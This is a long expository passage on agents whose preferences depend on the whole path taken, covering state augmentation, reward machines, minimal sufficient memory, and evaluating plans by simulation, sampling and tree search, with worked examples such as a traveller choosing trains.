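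For the traveller, the junction becomes two states, "junction, from Washington" and "junction, from Philadelphia", so the model has six states instead of five. Unlike the original model, it has suitable step rewards, which are 10 for the right leg out of each junction state and 0 for every other leg.

If the line also ran through a village before the junction, the village would have to be split into separate states too. The traveller has nothing to decide there, but already prefers one way of continuing the journey to the other. A single village state would lose the record of the departure city before the traveller could use it at the junction.

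Suppose a fair coin decides whether the traveller starts in Washington or Philadelphia. A policy that remembers the city always picks the right train and earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. A policy that forgets it must take the New York train with the same probability *q* after either start, so it earns

0.5 × 10*q* + 0.5 × 10(1 − *q*) = 5.

The *q* cancels, so every forgetful policy earns 5, including those that choose at random. Forgetting reduces the reward less when the start is easier to guess. If the traveller starts in Washington 90 per cent of the time, always going to New York earns 9. An unreliable memory can also help. With the fair coin, a traveller who recalls the right city 80 per cent of the time earns 8.

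*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee when someone has asked for it. Without a record of requests, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never, depending on how often people ask and the cost of making coffee. Adding one variable that records whether an order is still unserved solves the problem.

### How fast the memory can grow

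If we don't know which facts matter, we can let the agent remember its last *k* states. With *n* original states, this requires up to *n*ᵏ augmented states. If there are 100 states and the agent remembers the last five, the model could need 10 billion. The true number is often lower, because many sequences can't occur. In the traveller example, only four of the 125 three-state sequences can.

Remembering the whole past is always enough, but the number of possible pasts can grow exponentially with the length of the path. In the example of ten stages with two roads each, the graph has 31 states and the branching tree has 4,093 points. With twenty stages, the graph has 61 states and the tree has more than four million points.

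Most of this information is usually irrelevant. Suppose one road in the first stage charges a toll, and the agent's later preferences depend only on whether it paid. The agent then needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact, so twenty stages need at most 2 × 61 = 122 augmented states. A window would need many more, because it would have to reach back to the first stage from wherever the agent is.

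### Running totals

Some agents need to remember a number. Koenig, Muise and Sanner's *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* discusses agents whose utility is a nonlinear function of a path's total reward or cost. One example is a lunar rover that must reach a science target within an energy limit.

Suppose the limit is 10 units of energy, and success has utility 1 and failure 0. The rover can take a smooth route, which uses 5 units, or a steep one, which uses 3 or 8 with equal probability. If the rover has used 4 units so far, the smooth route will succeed and the steep one succeeds half the time. If it has used 6, the smooth route will fail and the steep one still succeeds half the time. Which route is better therefore depends on past energy use, so a state that lists only the rover's location is not enough to choose between them.

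Adding the running total to the state solves this, but the total can take any real value, so planning becomes slower. Some planners store a function for each location that gives the value of being there for every possible total. They often approximate this function with straight-line pieces.

An agent with an exponential utility function doesn't need to keep a running total of its reward. Suppose a total reward of *x* has utility 2ˣ. For an agent that has already collected 3, collecting another 4 gives a utility of 2³ × 2⁴. The past multiplies the value of every option by 8, so it can't change their order. According to Koenig and colleagues, exponential utilities are the only non-linear ones with this property. However, they can't represent an energy limit, and they imply that an agent's attitude to risk stays the same as it grows richer, whereas risk-averse people typically become less risk-averse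 as they do.

### Habits

In economics, a common form of memory is the habit stock, a number that represents the standard of living an agent has become used to. One version appears in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, by William Haskell. If *z* is the present habit stock and *c* is present consumption, the next habit stock is

*z*′ = α*z* + (1 − α)*c*,

where α is between 0 and 1. A high α means that habits change slowly. The utility of present consumption depends on *c* − *z*, the amount by which consumption exceeds the habit.

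Suppose the agent has 100 to spend over two periods, with no discounting. Its initial habit is 40, and α = 0.5. Each unit above the habit adds 1 to utility, and each unit below it subtracts 2.

| Spending | First period | New habit | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, then 60 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 |
| 60, then 40 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 | 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 | 0 |

The agent prefers to spend more later, which resembles the liking for improving sequences that Loewenstein and Prelec found.

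The habit also affects later choices. Suppose that in the second period the agent can have 50 for certain, or an even chance of 40 or 64. With a habit of 40, the certain amount is worth 10 and the gamble is worth (0 + 24)/2 = 12, so the agent gambles. With a habit of 50, the certain amount is worth 0 and the gamble is worth (−20 + 14)/2 = −3, so the agent takes the certain amount. An agent that forgot what it spent in the first period couldn't tell which choice was right.

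All past spending affects the habit stock, but older spending has less weight. With α = 0.5, spending in the last period has a weight of 0.5, spending in the period before it 0.25, and so on. The agent still needs to remember only one number, its current habit stock. If it starts with a habit of 40 and spends 60 and then 40, its habit rises to 50 and falls to 45. If it spends 40 and then 50 instead, its habit stays at 40 and then rises to 45. From then on, the agent can treat the two pasts as the same.

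### Reward machines

Other goals depend on how far the agent has got with a task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues represent such goals with reward machines, which they first proposed in 2018 and describe in *Reward Machines* (2020). A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them when certain events happen. On each step, it also outputs a reward, or a rule for calculating one from what the agent has just done.

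In one of their examples, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to "carrying coffee" when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it breaks a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward.

A robot that sees only its location can't predict its reward, because arriving at the office is worth 1 with coffee and 0 without. It can if it also sees the state of the machine. If the building has 100 squares, the robot needs to distinguish at most 200 pairs of location and machine state while the task lasts. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a policy based on these pairs earns the same expected return in the enlarged model as in the original one.

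A reward machine for the traveller would have an initial state, one for journeys from Washington and one for journeys from Philadelphia. It would still work if the line had fifty stations before the junction, while a window would have to hold more than fifty states.

A reward machine's memory is also limited because it has a finite number of internal states. It can use four states to count up to three visits to a place, but it can't keep an unlimited count. It can't track the rover's running total either, unless we round the total to a finite number of levels.

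Designers can often derive the automaton from a written description of the goal. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached rewards to formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Koenig and colleagues give the example of a robot that should always serve customers within five time units of their request. To follow that rule for one customer at a time, the robot only has to remember whether a request is open and for how long.

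Ordinary reward machines can only output fixed rewards, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises them to rewards that vary at random. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) addresses how an agent recognises the relevant events. A robot with a camera receives images, which it must translate into facts such as "the robot has picked up coffee" before a reward machine can use them.

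### The smallest sufficient memory

In these examples, someone who knew the goal chose what the agent should remember. Haskell's July 2026 paper instead uses the agent's preferences to derive what it must remember. The paper covers problems with a fixed number of periods. In each period the agent observes a state and chooses how much to consume, and a plan specifies consumption for every possible sequence of future states.

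Haskell applies his axioms to pairs of a past and a plan. The agent must be able to compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one, for example. There are six axioms:

- **Weak order.** In each period, the agent can compare any two such pairs, and its ranking is transitive.
- **Continuity.** The ranking doesn't jump when the past or the plan changes very slightly.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Take two plans with the same consumption today. If the agent will like the rest of plan A at least as much as the rest of plan B whatever state comes next, it likes A at least as much as B today.
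- **Terminal compatibility.** In the last period, the agent ranks complete histories by a utility function that the model supplies.
- **Compensated monotonicity.** More consumption today is better if we adjust the later plan so that the agent is equally well off in every possible next state. Without the adjustment, higher consumption could make the agent worse off by raising its habit.
- **Weak separability.** The agent's ranking of risks to its future utility doesn't depend on how much it consumes today.

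Haskell also assumes that for every risky continuation, there is an equally good one that gives the same utility in every next state. He then proves that the agent can calculate the utility of a plan one period at a time:

U(past, plan) = W(past, *c*, M(past, next utilities)).

The function M reduces the utilities of the possible next states to a single number, and W combines this number with today's consumption *c*. For an agent that maximises expected utility, M is the probability-weighted average. The axioms don't include independence, so M can also give extra weight to bad outcomes.

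So far the agent has to remember everything, because W and M both depend on the whole past. Haskell reduces the memory by merging pasts. He merges two pasts of the same length if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same present state.
2. For every plan the agent could follow from there, it is indifferent between having one past and having the other.
3. If we extend both pasts by the same consumption and the same next state, they still meet these conditions.

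When nothing remains to happen, he merges two complete histories if they have the same utility.

The condition about extensions is needed even when the agent is indifferent between two pasts under every plan. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 from predicting the weather correctly. In one past it predicted rain, in the other it predicted a dry day, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. Every plan then has the same expected utility after either prediction. Once the weather is known, however, the two pasts differ in utility by 1. If the agent had merged them, it could no longer work out its own utility.

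### The rule applied to the traveller

The traveller chooses trains rather than amounts of consumption, so Haskell's theorem doesn't strictly cover the example, but we can still apply the rule for merging. Washington – junction and Philadelphia – junction end in the same state. If the traveller goes on to New York, the first leads to a utility of 10 and the second to 0. The traveller isn't indifferent between these two pasts, so they can't be merged, and the junction needs two augmented states. Two pasts that differ only in where the traveller sat on the train from Washington would merge. The four complete journeys reduce to two groups, those worth 10 and those worth 0.

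The rule can also separate pasts that call for the same choices. In an earlier example, the line through Washington had a fine view worth 5, and the line through Philadelphia had one worth 2. If rewards add up, the view makes no difference to what the traveller should do at the junction. But if utility covers the whole journey, every plan is worth 3 more after the Washington line. The traveller isn't indifferent between the two pasts, so the rule keeps them apart. (If utility covered only what is still to come, they would merge.)

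An agent that only has to choose well may therefore need less memory than Haskell's rule gives it. The extra memory lets the agent calculate how good its whole path is. This memory also depends on comparisons between different pasts, which can be doubted for the same reason as the completeness axiom. Haskell needs these comparisons because he would have no easy way to connect the rankings if he started only with a separate ranking of plans for each past.

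### Why no smaller memory would work

Suppose another memory treats two pasts as the same. To be sufficient, it must include the present state, so the two pasts end in the same state. It must also let the agent calculate the utility of every plan, so the agent must be indifferent between the two pasts under every plan. The agent must also be able to update the memory from its present content, the agent's consumption and the next state. So if we extend both pasts in the same way, they still have the same memory, and the argument applies again to the extended pasts.

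The two pasts therefore meet all of Haskell's conditions, so his rule merges them too. No sufficient memory can merge pasts that his rule keeps separate, so his rule gives the smallest sufficient memory.

The smallest memory can still be large. If an agent assigns unrelated utilities to all 1,024 paths in the ten-stage example, it must keep almost all pasts distinct until the end. The result also reduces only the memory we add to the original states, not the states themselves.

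An agent that remembers enough of the past to determine its preferences may still not remember enough to plan, because the past can also affect what it is able to do. For example, two pasts might be equally good under every plan, although the agent bought a ticket in only one. The augmented state must then include the ticket. Haskell proves that if the available choices depend only on the augmented state and vary continuously with it, some policy based on that state is as good as any policy that uses the whole past.

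### Separating beliefs from tastes

A remembered event can change what an agent expects or what it enjoys. After a flood, someone may think another flood is more likely, or may enjoy living by the river less. In Haskell's formula, beliefs and attitudes to risk belong to M, while present enjoyment and patience belong to W. Under two further conditions, he shows how to divide the memory into a part that affects M and a part that affects W.

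The first of these, rectangularity, requires that the possible memories have the same structure in every original state. This lets us hold a memory fixed and compare its effects in different states. Rectangularity would fail if the traveller's train could stop at the junction, where the city of departure matters, or at another town, where it doesn't, because there would be two possible memories at the junction and only one in the town.

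Haskell also requires the division to be exhaustive, which means that any two different memories must differ in their effect on M, on W or on both.

These conditions don't guarantee that beliefs and tastes have separate causes. In one of Haskell's examples, the memory is a number *m* that represents anxiety, defined as the agent's subjective probability of a disaster in the next period. It rises after each disaster and falls after each normal period. Anxiety is also unpleasant, and directly lowers utility by an amount proportional to *m*². Haskell notes that the agent's behaviour may reflect either pessimism or the unpleasantness of anxiety. We could still formally divide the memory into one part for beliefs and one for tastes, but both parts would be copies of *m*.

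### Goals with different time preferences

An agent may need a memory even if none of its goals requires one. In Pitis's example of work and play, where play loses its value faster than work when delayed, the best plan is to play for one day and then work forever. But an agent without a memory faces the same decision each morning, so it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

We can represent what the agent has forgotten as a weight on each goal. On the first day both weights are 1. Playing that day gains 0.5, and delaying work by a day loses 3.00 − 2.70 = 0.30, so playing is better. Viewed from the first day, play on the second day counts for 0.5 of its original value and work for 0.9. The weight of play relative to work has fallen to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Playing now gains only 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, which is less than 0.30, so the agent should work. The relative weight keeps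 falling, so the agent should never play again. An agent without a memory resets both weights to 1 every morning.

The same reasoning explains the general result. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if an agent's goals and its overall preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the agent is indifferent between any two options that are equally good for every goal, then its overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities for its goals, plus a constant. After one step, each goal's discount factor multiplies its term in the sum. If all the factors are equal, the weights keep their proportions and the agent can go on using the original ones. Otherwise, it has to keep track of how the proportions change.

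Pitis shows that the agent needs to remember only one number per goal. At each step, the agent multiplies that number by the goal's discount factor and divides it by the discount factor for its overall preferences. For work and play, the relative weight depends only on how many days have passed, so the agent could use a calendar instead. It would need the stored numbers if the discount factors depended on its actions.

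The theorem doesn't determine the discount factor for the overall preferences, and Pitis regards choosing it as a normative question. An agent that follows this rule is also bound forever by its initial weights. Pitis suggests mixing the updated weights with fresh ones at each step, so that the influence of the initial weights fades.

He tests this on a person who at first wants to play every day, but whose preferences shift over ten days toward playing only occasionally. With no memory, the person plays for five days and then one day in every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If the updated weights count for 95 per cent of the mixture, the person plays once, works for 23 days, and then plays one day in every ten. This is worth 3.163, almost as much as the 3.200 the person would get if the first day's weights never faded.

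### Does augmentation only relabel the problem?

Adding information to the state can always remove a goal's dependence on the past, "except for pathological cases", according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. A sceptic might say that this state augmentation achieves nothing, because it only moves the past into the description of the state.

The sceptic is right that path dependence is relative to a description of states. If the description can include the whole past, we learn nothing about an agent by saying that it cares only about its final state. But we usually have independent reasons for choosing certain states, such as what the agent can observe or what we need to know to predict what happens next. Once we have fixed the states, how much of the past we have to add to them is a substantive question. We add nothing for a person with memoryless preferences, one yes-or-no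 fact for the traveller, and a number for an agent with a habit.

A small memory also reduces the computation needed for planning. Standard planning methods work backwards from the end and calculate the best value for each state once. In the toll-road example with twenty stages, they would calculate values for at most 122 augmented states instead of the four million points in the tree.

A reward machine can also speed up learning. The building works the same way whether or not the robot is carrying coffee, so after each step the robot can use the machine to work out what reward it would have received in the machine's other states, and learn from those cases too. In experiments on several kinds of task, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using the machine's structure helped agents learn from less experience and find better policies.

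None of this helps a designer who doesn't know which facts about the past matter. Haskell's rule identifies them in principle, but applying it requires knowing the agent's preferences over every plan after every past. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, try to infer the memory from data instead. Their method searches for a reward machine that accounts for the agent's observed rewards, and it doesn't need a list of relevant events to start from. In simulated tasks, including a version of the office with the coffee, it recovered reward functions that depended on the past.

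## How does an agent evaluate a plan by simulating its futures?

An agent that has a utility for every path, and remembers enough of the past to act on it, may still not know which path a policy will lead to. It can compare policies by simulating each one:

1. Fix a policy.
2. Generate the complete paths the policy may lead to.
3. Find the utility of each path.
4. Average these utilities, weighting each by the agent's subjective probability for that path.

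If π stands for the policy, the result is its expected utility:

EU(π) = Σ P(path | π) × u(path).

The agent repeats this for every policy it is considering and picks one with the highest expected utility.

### Path probabilities and mixtures of models

The probability of a path is the product of one factor for each step. gamma-opt's *Path-based model*, which documents a program for solving planning problems, separates the factors for chance events from the factors for decisions. When the policy never chooses at random, the factor for a decision is 1 if the policy makes that choice and 0 if it doesn't. A path that includes a choice the policy doesn't make therefore has probability 0, and the probability of any other path is the product of its chance factors.

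An agent may also be unsure how the world works. It can then consider several models, give each model *m* a credence w(*m*), and average their predictions:

P(path | π) = Σ w(*m*) × P(path | π, *m*).

Suppose again that a fair coin decides where the traveller starts. At the junction, the traveller books a seat to New York or Boston. The Boston train always reaches Boston. For the New York train, the traveller has credence 0.75 in a model where it always reaches New York, and 0.25 in a model where it is diverted to Boston with probability 0.8. The overall probability of a diversion is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

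Research on idealised general-purpose agents uses the same kind of average over a much larger set of models. The best-known agent, AIXI, follows the policy that is optimal for a mixture of possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines this mixture for any countable class of environments, each with a prior probability. AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces that sum with a utility for the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

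### Listing the traveller's paths

Take the policy of booking New York after Washington and Boston after Philadelphia. It has four possible combinations of path and model:

| Path | New York train | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington – junction – New York | reliable | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Washington – junction – New York | unreliable | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.025 | 10 | 0.25 |
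| Washington – junction – Boston | unreliable | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Philadelphia – junction – Boston | either | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

The probabilities add up to 1 and the products to 9, so this policy has an expected utility of 9. The same calculation gives 5 for always booking New York, 5 for always booking Boston, and 1 for booking the wrong city each time.

Because the traveller's paths are worth either 10 or 0, maximising expected utility here means maximising the probability of a good journey, which is 90 per cent under the best policy. Haddawy and Hanks proved that this equivalence holds only for utilities with two levels. If some good journeys were better than others, the plan most likely to produce a good journey would not always be the best one.

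### Working backwards from the ends

Listing every path for every policy quickly becomes impractical. Ten separate decision points with two options each give 1,024 policies. The agent can avoid most of this work by starting at the ends of the paths and working backward, choosing the best option at each decision point.

At the ends, the values are simply the utilities of the four journeys. One step earlier, the traveller is at the junction and can calculate the value of each booking:

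| Past | Book New York | Book Boston |
|---|---|---|
| From Washington | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0 |
| From Philadelphia | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 10 |

The traveller should book New York if they reach the junction from Washington, which makes that arrival worth 8, and Boston if they reach it from Philadelphia, which makes that arrival worth 10. At the coin toss one step earlier, the expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, the same answer as before.

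In general, the value V(*h*) of a partial path *h* is that of the best action available, averaged over what may happen next:

V(*h*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *h*, *a*) × V(*h*, *a*, *s*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the value of a complete path is its utility. This works because the expected utility of a policy is a weighted average of the values of its continuations. Improving one continuation, and leaving the others alone, can never lower that average.

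Working backward fails if the junction is the same state whichever city the traveller left from. The traveller would then have to give New York a single value, although it is worth 10 after Washington and 0 after Philadelphia. The average, 5, doesn't help because Boston also averages 5, so both bookings look equally good. The calculation needs the augmented state, which records the departure city.

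Some planners work backwards using the whole probability distribution of future rewards, not just the average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites a finding that, without a running total of rewards, these planners can optimise only exponential utilities. It shows that adding the total lets them optimise a broader class of utilities.

### Why the agent must score whole paths before averaging

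When utility depends on the path, an agent can misjudge a plan if it considers only the probability of being in each state at each time.

Suppose that both trains are reliable. One policy always matches the destination to the departure city, and another always mismatches them:

| Chance of being in each place | Always match | Always mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Washington ½, Philadelphia ½ | Washington ½, Philadelphia ½ |
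| In the middle | junction 1 | junction 1 |
| At the end | New York ½, Boston ½ | New York ½, Boston ½ |
| Expected utility | 10 | 0 |

Both policies give each state the same chance at every time, but one always produces a journey worth 10 and the other always produces a journey worth 0. The policies differ in which starts go with which ends, and the chances at each separate time leave that out. If the New York train is made unreliable again, both policies end in New York 40 per cent of the time and in Boston 60 per cent, though one is worth 9 and the other 1.

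The two policies also match in how often they use each leg of the network, so any additive utility gives them the same value. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a general version of this in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. Under mild conditions, for every policy that uses memory, there is a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state just as often on average. Such a pair earns the same expected sum of rewards but can produce very different paths.

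In one example, an agent can repeatedly choose to stay or leave. One policy uses memory to stay exactly once and then leave, while another tosses a fair coin to decide each time. Ignoring discounting, both stay once on average. But if the agent wants to stay exactly once, the policy with memory always succeeds, while the coin-tossing policy succeeds only a quarter of the time, when the first toss gives "stay" and the second gives "leave".

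A similar problem arises for goals about how an agent divides its time. For example, a guard's goal might be to spend half of each night in each of two buildings. An even split is worth 1, and a night spent entirely in one building is worth 0. If the guard tosses a coin at dusk to choose one building for the whole night, the average share of time over the two outcomes is half in each building. Scoring this average gives the plan a 1, but scoring each possible night and then averaging the scores gives it a 0.

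Many planning methods for such goals score the average over a very large number of runs, which suits an agent that is judged on all those runs together. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, study agents that have only one run. They prove that the best policy may then have to depend on the agent's past, even though a policy that uses only the current state is enough when the goal is to do well on average.

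The frequencies within one path also leave out the order of the states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from October 2026, describes them as a "bag of states". This record would be enough for the traveller, since it would include both cities, but not for the robot that must bring coffee to the office, because going to the office before picking up the coffee produces the same bag.

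### Policies that react to events

Step 2 of the procedure simulates a policy, not a fixed list of actions. The best fixed lists for the traveller, such as "go to the junction and book New York", are worth 5. Under the policy worth 9, the traveller's booking depends on what has happened.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example of an agent that uses a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30 per cent. The forecast is "rainy" on 60 per cent of the days when it rains and 10 per cent of the days when it doesn't. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 70 in rain and 20 otherwise, and leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 100 otherwise.

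Always leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and always taking it is worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35. Taking it only when the forecast says "rainy" gives four cases:

| Weather and forecast | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, not "rainy" | 0.63 | 100 | 63 |
| Dry, "rainy" | 0.07 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Rain, "rainy" | 0.18 | 70 | 12.6 |
| Rain, not "rainy" | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

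This policy is worth 77, more than either fixed action. A simulation that fixed the action in advance would never discover it.

A simulation can also make the opposite mistake and let the agent react to things it won't know. Suppose the planner generates the weather first and then chooses the best action for it. The agent takes the umbrella only when it will rain, for an average of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91. No real policy can achieve this, since the agent sees only the forecast. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) notes that planning separately for each sampled future gives an upper bound on the true value.

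Overestimating one option, or an opponent's options, can change an agent's decision. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can either leave with a score of −0.6 or play. The second player doesn't see the first player's move, so playing is worth 0 on average. But a planner that solves each case separately has the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so playing appears to be worth −1, which is worse than leaving. To avoid this error, the planner must make each simulated player act the same way in situations that player can't tell apart.

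### Keeping one model for each simulated path

The same care applies to mixtures of models. Suppose the traveller will take the New York train twice. A planner could simulate each trip with a fresh 20 per cent chance of diversion. It could also draw one of the two models at the start, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and use it for both trips. These methods give different probabilities:

| Diversions in two trips | Same model for both trips | Fresh draw for each trip |
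|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| One | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both methods give an average of 0.4 diversions, so an agent that loses a fixed amount per diversion can use either. But if one diversion is a nuisance and two would get the traveller fired, fresh draws underestimate the chance of being fired by a factor of four.

Keeping one model throughout a simulation is correct because the train is either reliable or unreliable throughout. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives this reason for drawing a model once per simulation. The planner could instead update the traveller's beliefs after each simulated trip. A diversion would prove that the train is unreliable and raise the chance of another to 0.8, so the probability of two diversions would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An uneventful trip would lower the chance of a diversion to 0.05, so the probability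 of two uneventful trips would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Both probabilities match those in the middle column. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a lemma that justifies drawing the model once instead of updating beliefs along the way.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, built a planner on this idea, which avoids updating beliefs at every simulated step. They proved that the planner's estimates approach the best value possible given the agent's beliefs. In a standard maze task, it earned an average reward of 965, while the best of the other methods they listed earned 818. The rewards in these tasks were additive, but the planner keeps a separate record for each history, so it could also use a utility assigned to each complete path.

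An agent that is uncertain about the model may also need more information than the present state. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that when the agent doesn't know which model is right, a value calculated within one model is not the value of being in that state. The paper's method finds policies that depend only on the present state and the time. Policies that use the past could in principle do better, but in the paper's tests the existing algorithms for finding them produced worse results.

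### Sampling paths

If there are too many paths to list, the agent can generate a random sample of them and average their utilities. It must sample paths according to the probabilities it assigns them. Likely paths then appear more often in the sample, so the average needs no further weighting.

The typical error of the estimate is the standard error, σ/√N. Here N is the number of sampled paths, and σ is the standard deviation of their utilities, which measures how far the utility of a single path tends to lie from the average. For a traveller who books New York after Washington, the average is 8. Good journeys lie 2 above it and bad ones 8 below it, so

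σ = √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8²) = √16 = 4.

With 1,600 simulated journeys, the standard error is 4/√1,600 = 0.1. About 95 per cent of such estimates will fall between 7.8 and 8.2. Halving the error would take four times as many journeys, or 6,400.

The number of possible paths doesn't appear in the formula, so if σ is moderate, an agent can estimate the value of one policy with a few thousand samples even when there are more possible paths than atoms in the universe. The precision the agent needs depends on the decision. The traveller leaving Washington needs very few samples to see that booking New York, worth 8, beats booking Boston, worth 0. To compare two policies whose values differ by 0.1, the traveller would need many more than 1,600.

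### Rare but weighty paths

Sampling works badly when much of the expected utility comes from paths that rarely occur. Suppose a policy leads to a disaster worth −100,000 with probability 1 in 10,000. The disaster lowers the policy's expected utility by 10, as much as the difference between the traveller's best and worst journeys. But the probability that the disaster never occurs in 1,600 simulations is 0.9999¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 85 per cent.

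The agent could not then detect the problem from its sample. It would calculate σ from the ordinary paths and conclude that its estimate was precise. The true σ is about 1,000, so the true standard error is about 25, and reducing it to 0.1 would take around 100 million simulations.

An agent that knows about the danger can simulate it more often and correct for this afterwards. For example, it could include the disaster in half of its simulations and multiply the utility of each of those paths by 0.0002, the ratio of the true probability to the simulated one. It would multiply the utilities of the other paths by 1.9998. The estimate remains correct on average and has a much smaller error. This doesn't help if the agent's model leaves out the disaster.

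### Errors in the model

More samples reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct wrong probabilities. If the New York train actually goes to Boston half the time, booking it from Washington is worth 5, but a million simulations based on the traveller's beliefs will still give a value close to 8.

Errors can also build up along a path. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 100 steps of a path right only about 37 per cent of the time. An early mistake can matter a great deal when an agent's utility depends on the path. If the simulation records the wrong departure city, the agent will rank the options in reverse at every later choice.

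If the model's error at each step is bounded, so is the error in a plan's expected utility. Suppose the model's probability for any event in the next step is never wrong by more than ε, whatever came before. Over *n* steps, its probability for any set of paths can be wrong by at most *n*ε, and its expected utility by at most *n*ε times the gap between the best and worst utilities. With ten steps, ε = 0.01 and utilities from 0 to 10, the error in expected utility is at most 10 × 0.01 × 10 = 1.

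A model that is right in almost every situation can still be wrong in the ones that decide the outcome. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write the rules of small games as code, which a planner used to simulate moves. The code first had to reproduce every move in a sample of random games. In one game, the description of the rules left out a tie-break that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

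Code without this rule could pass the test, and it was correct for at least 98 per cent of the states the planner visited. But a planner that used a model without the rule won only 40.4 per cent of its games against a planner with the full rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides had the full rules.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule that the test may fail to detect:

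danger = cost × (1 − *r*)ᴺ,

where *r* is the probability that a random game involves the rule and N is the number of games in the test. With a cost of 0.091 and *r* = 0.025, a test of 20 games leaves a danger of about 0.055, and a test of 200 games leaves less than 0.001. The formula assumes that a test which includes the rule will lead to a correct model. In the experiments, this often failed, because the language models didn't work out the missing rule from examples.

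These are small games, and Aguilar Martín designed the tie-break rule to cause trouble. He found no such gap when the games were small and their rules were complete. Still, the results suggest that it is better to test models on the paths the planner will consider. In another purpose-built game, a faulty function for inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

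### Tree search

Sampling estimates the value of a given policy, but the agent also has to find a good one. Monte Carlo tree search does both by building up part of the branching tree and spending most of its simulations on promising branches. Each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present situation, the planner follows the tree it has built so far, choosing actions by a rule described below.
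2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point.
3. **Simulation.** It continues from there with a simple policy, such as choosing at random, until the path is complete.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the result to the averages of all the points it passed through.

If the path has no natural end, the planner has to cut the simulation off somewhere, which introduces a further error.

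In the selection stage, the planner usually gives each action a score of

average + *c* × √(ln N / *n*),

where N is the number of visits to the present point, *n* is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and *c* controls how much it explores. Suppose the traveller has visited the junction from Washington in 100 simulations, booking New York 96 times and Boston 4 times. We rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and set *c* = 1. If the averages are 0.8 and 0, the scores are 0.8 + 0.22 = 1.02 for New York and 0 + 1.07 = 1.07 for Boston. The next simulation will therefore try Boston again, in case the first four results were misleading. As its count grows, Boston's score falls and the planner returns to New York.

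Two branches of the tree may lead to the same state. A planner can represent that state as one shared node or as a separate node for each sequence of actions, and *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) illustrates both. Sharing saves work when preferences are memoryless, but a planner for the traveller needs separate nodes because the traveller's preferences depend on the path taken.

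Santos and colleagues use tree search when an agent's goal depends on how often it visits each state in a single run. They augment the state with a running record of visits and score the record when the run ends. As the number of simulations grows, the search approaches the best policy for runs of that length.

They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve all large cases quickly. Their proof uses an agent that passes through a series of stages, each with a number that it can include or leave out. The agent does best if the included numbers add up to an exact target. Deciding whether it can hit the target is the subset sum problem, which is known to be hard. The difficulty arises because the value of each choice depends on all the others, and it remains even when there is no uncertainty about the world.

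The worst case may be rare in practice. Santos and colleagues tested their planner on nine combinations of task and environment, letting it run 4,000 simulations before each action. It did better than a policy optimised for average frequencies in eight and about equally well in the ninth. When the agent had to imitate another agent's behaviour on a simulated frozen lake, for example, the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.02. They ran each test only ten times, on small problems. The method also needs a simulator of the environment, and the record of visits may become too large in environments with many states and actions.

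### Recent planners that score whole trajectories

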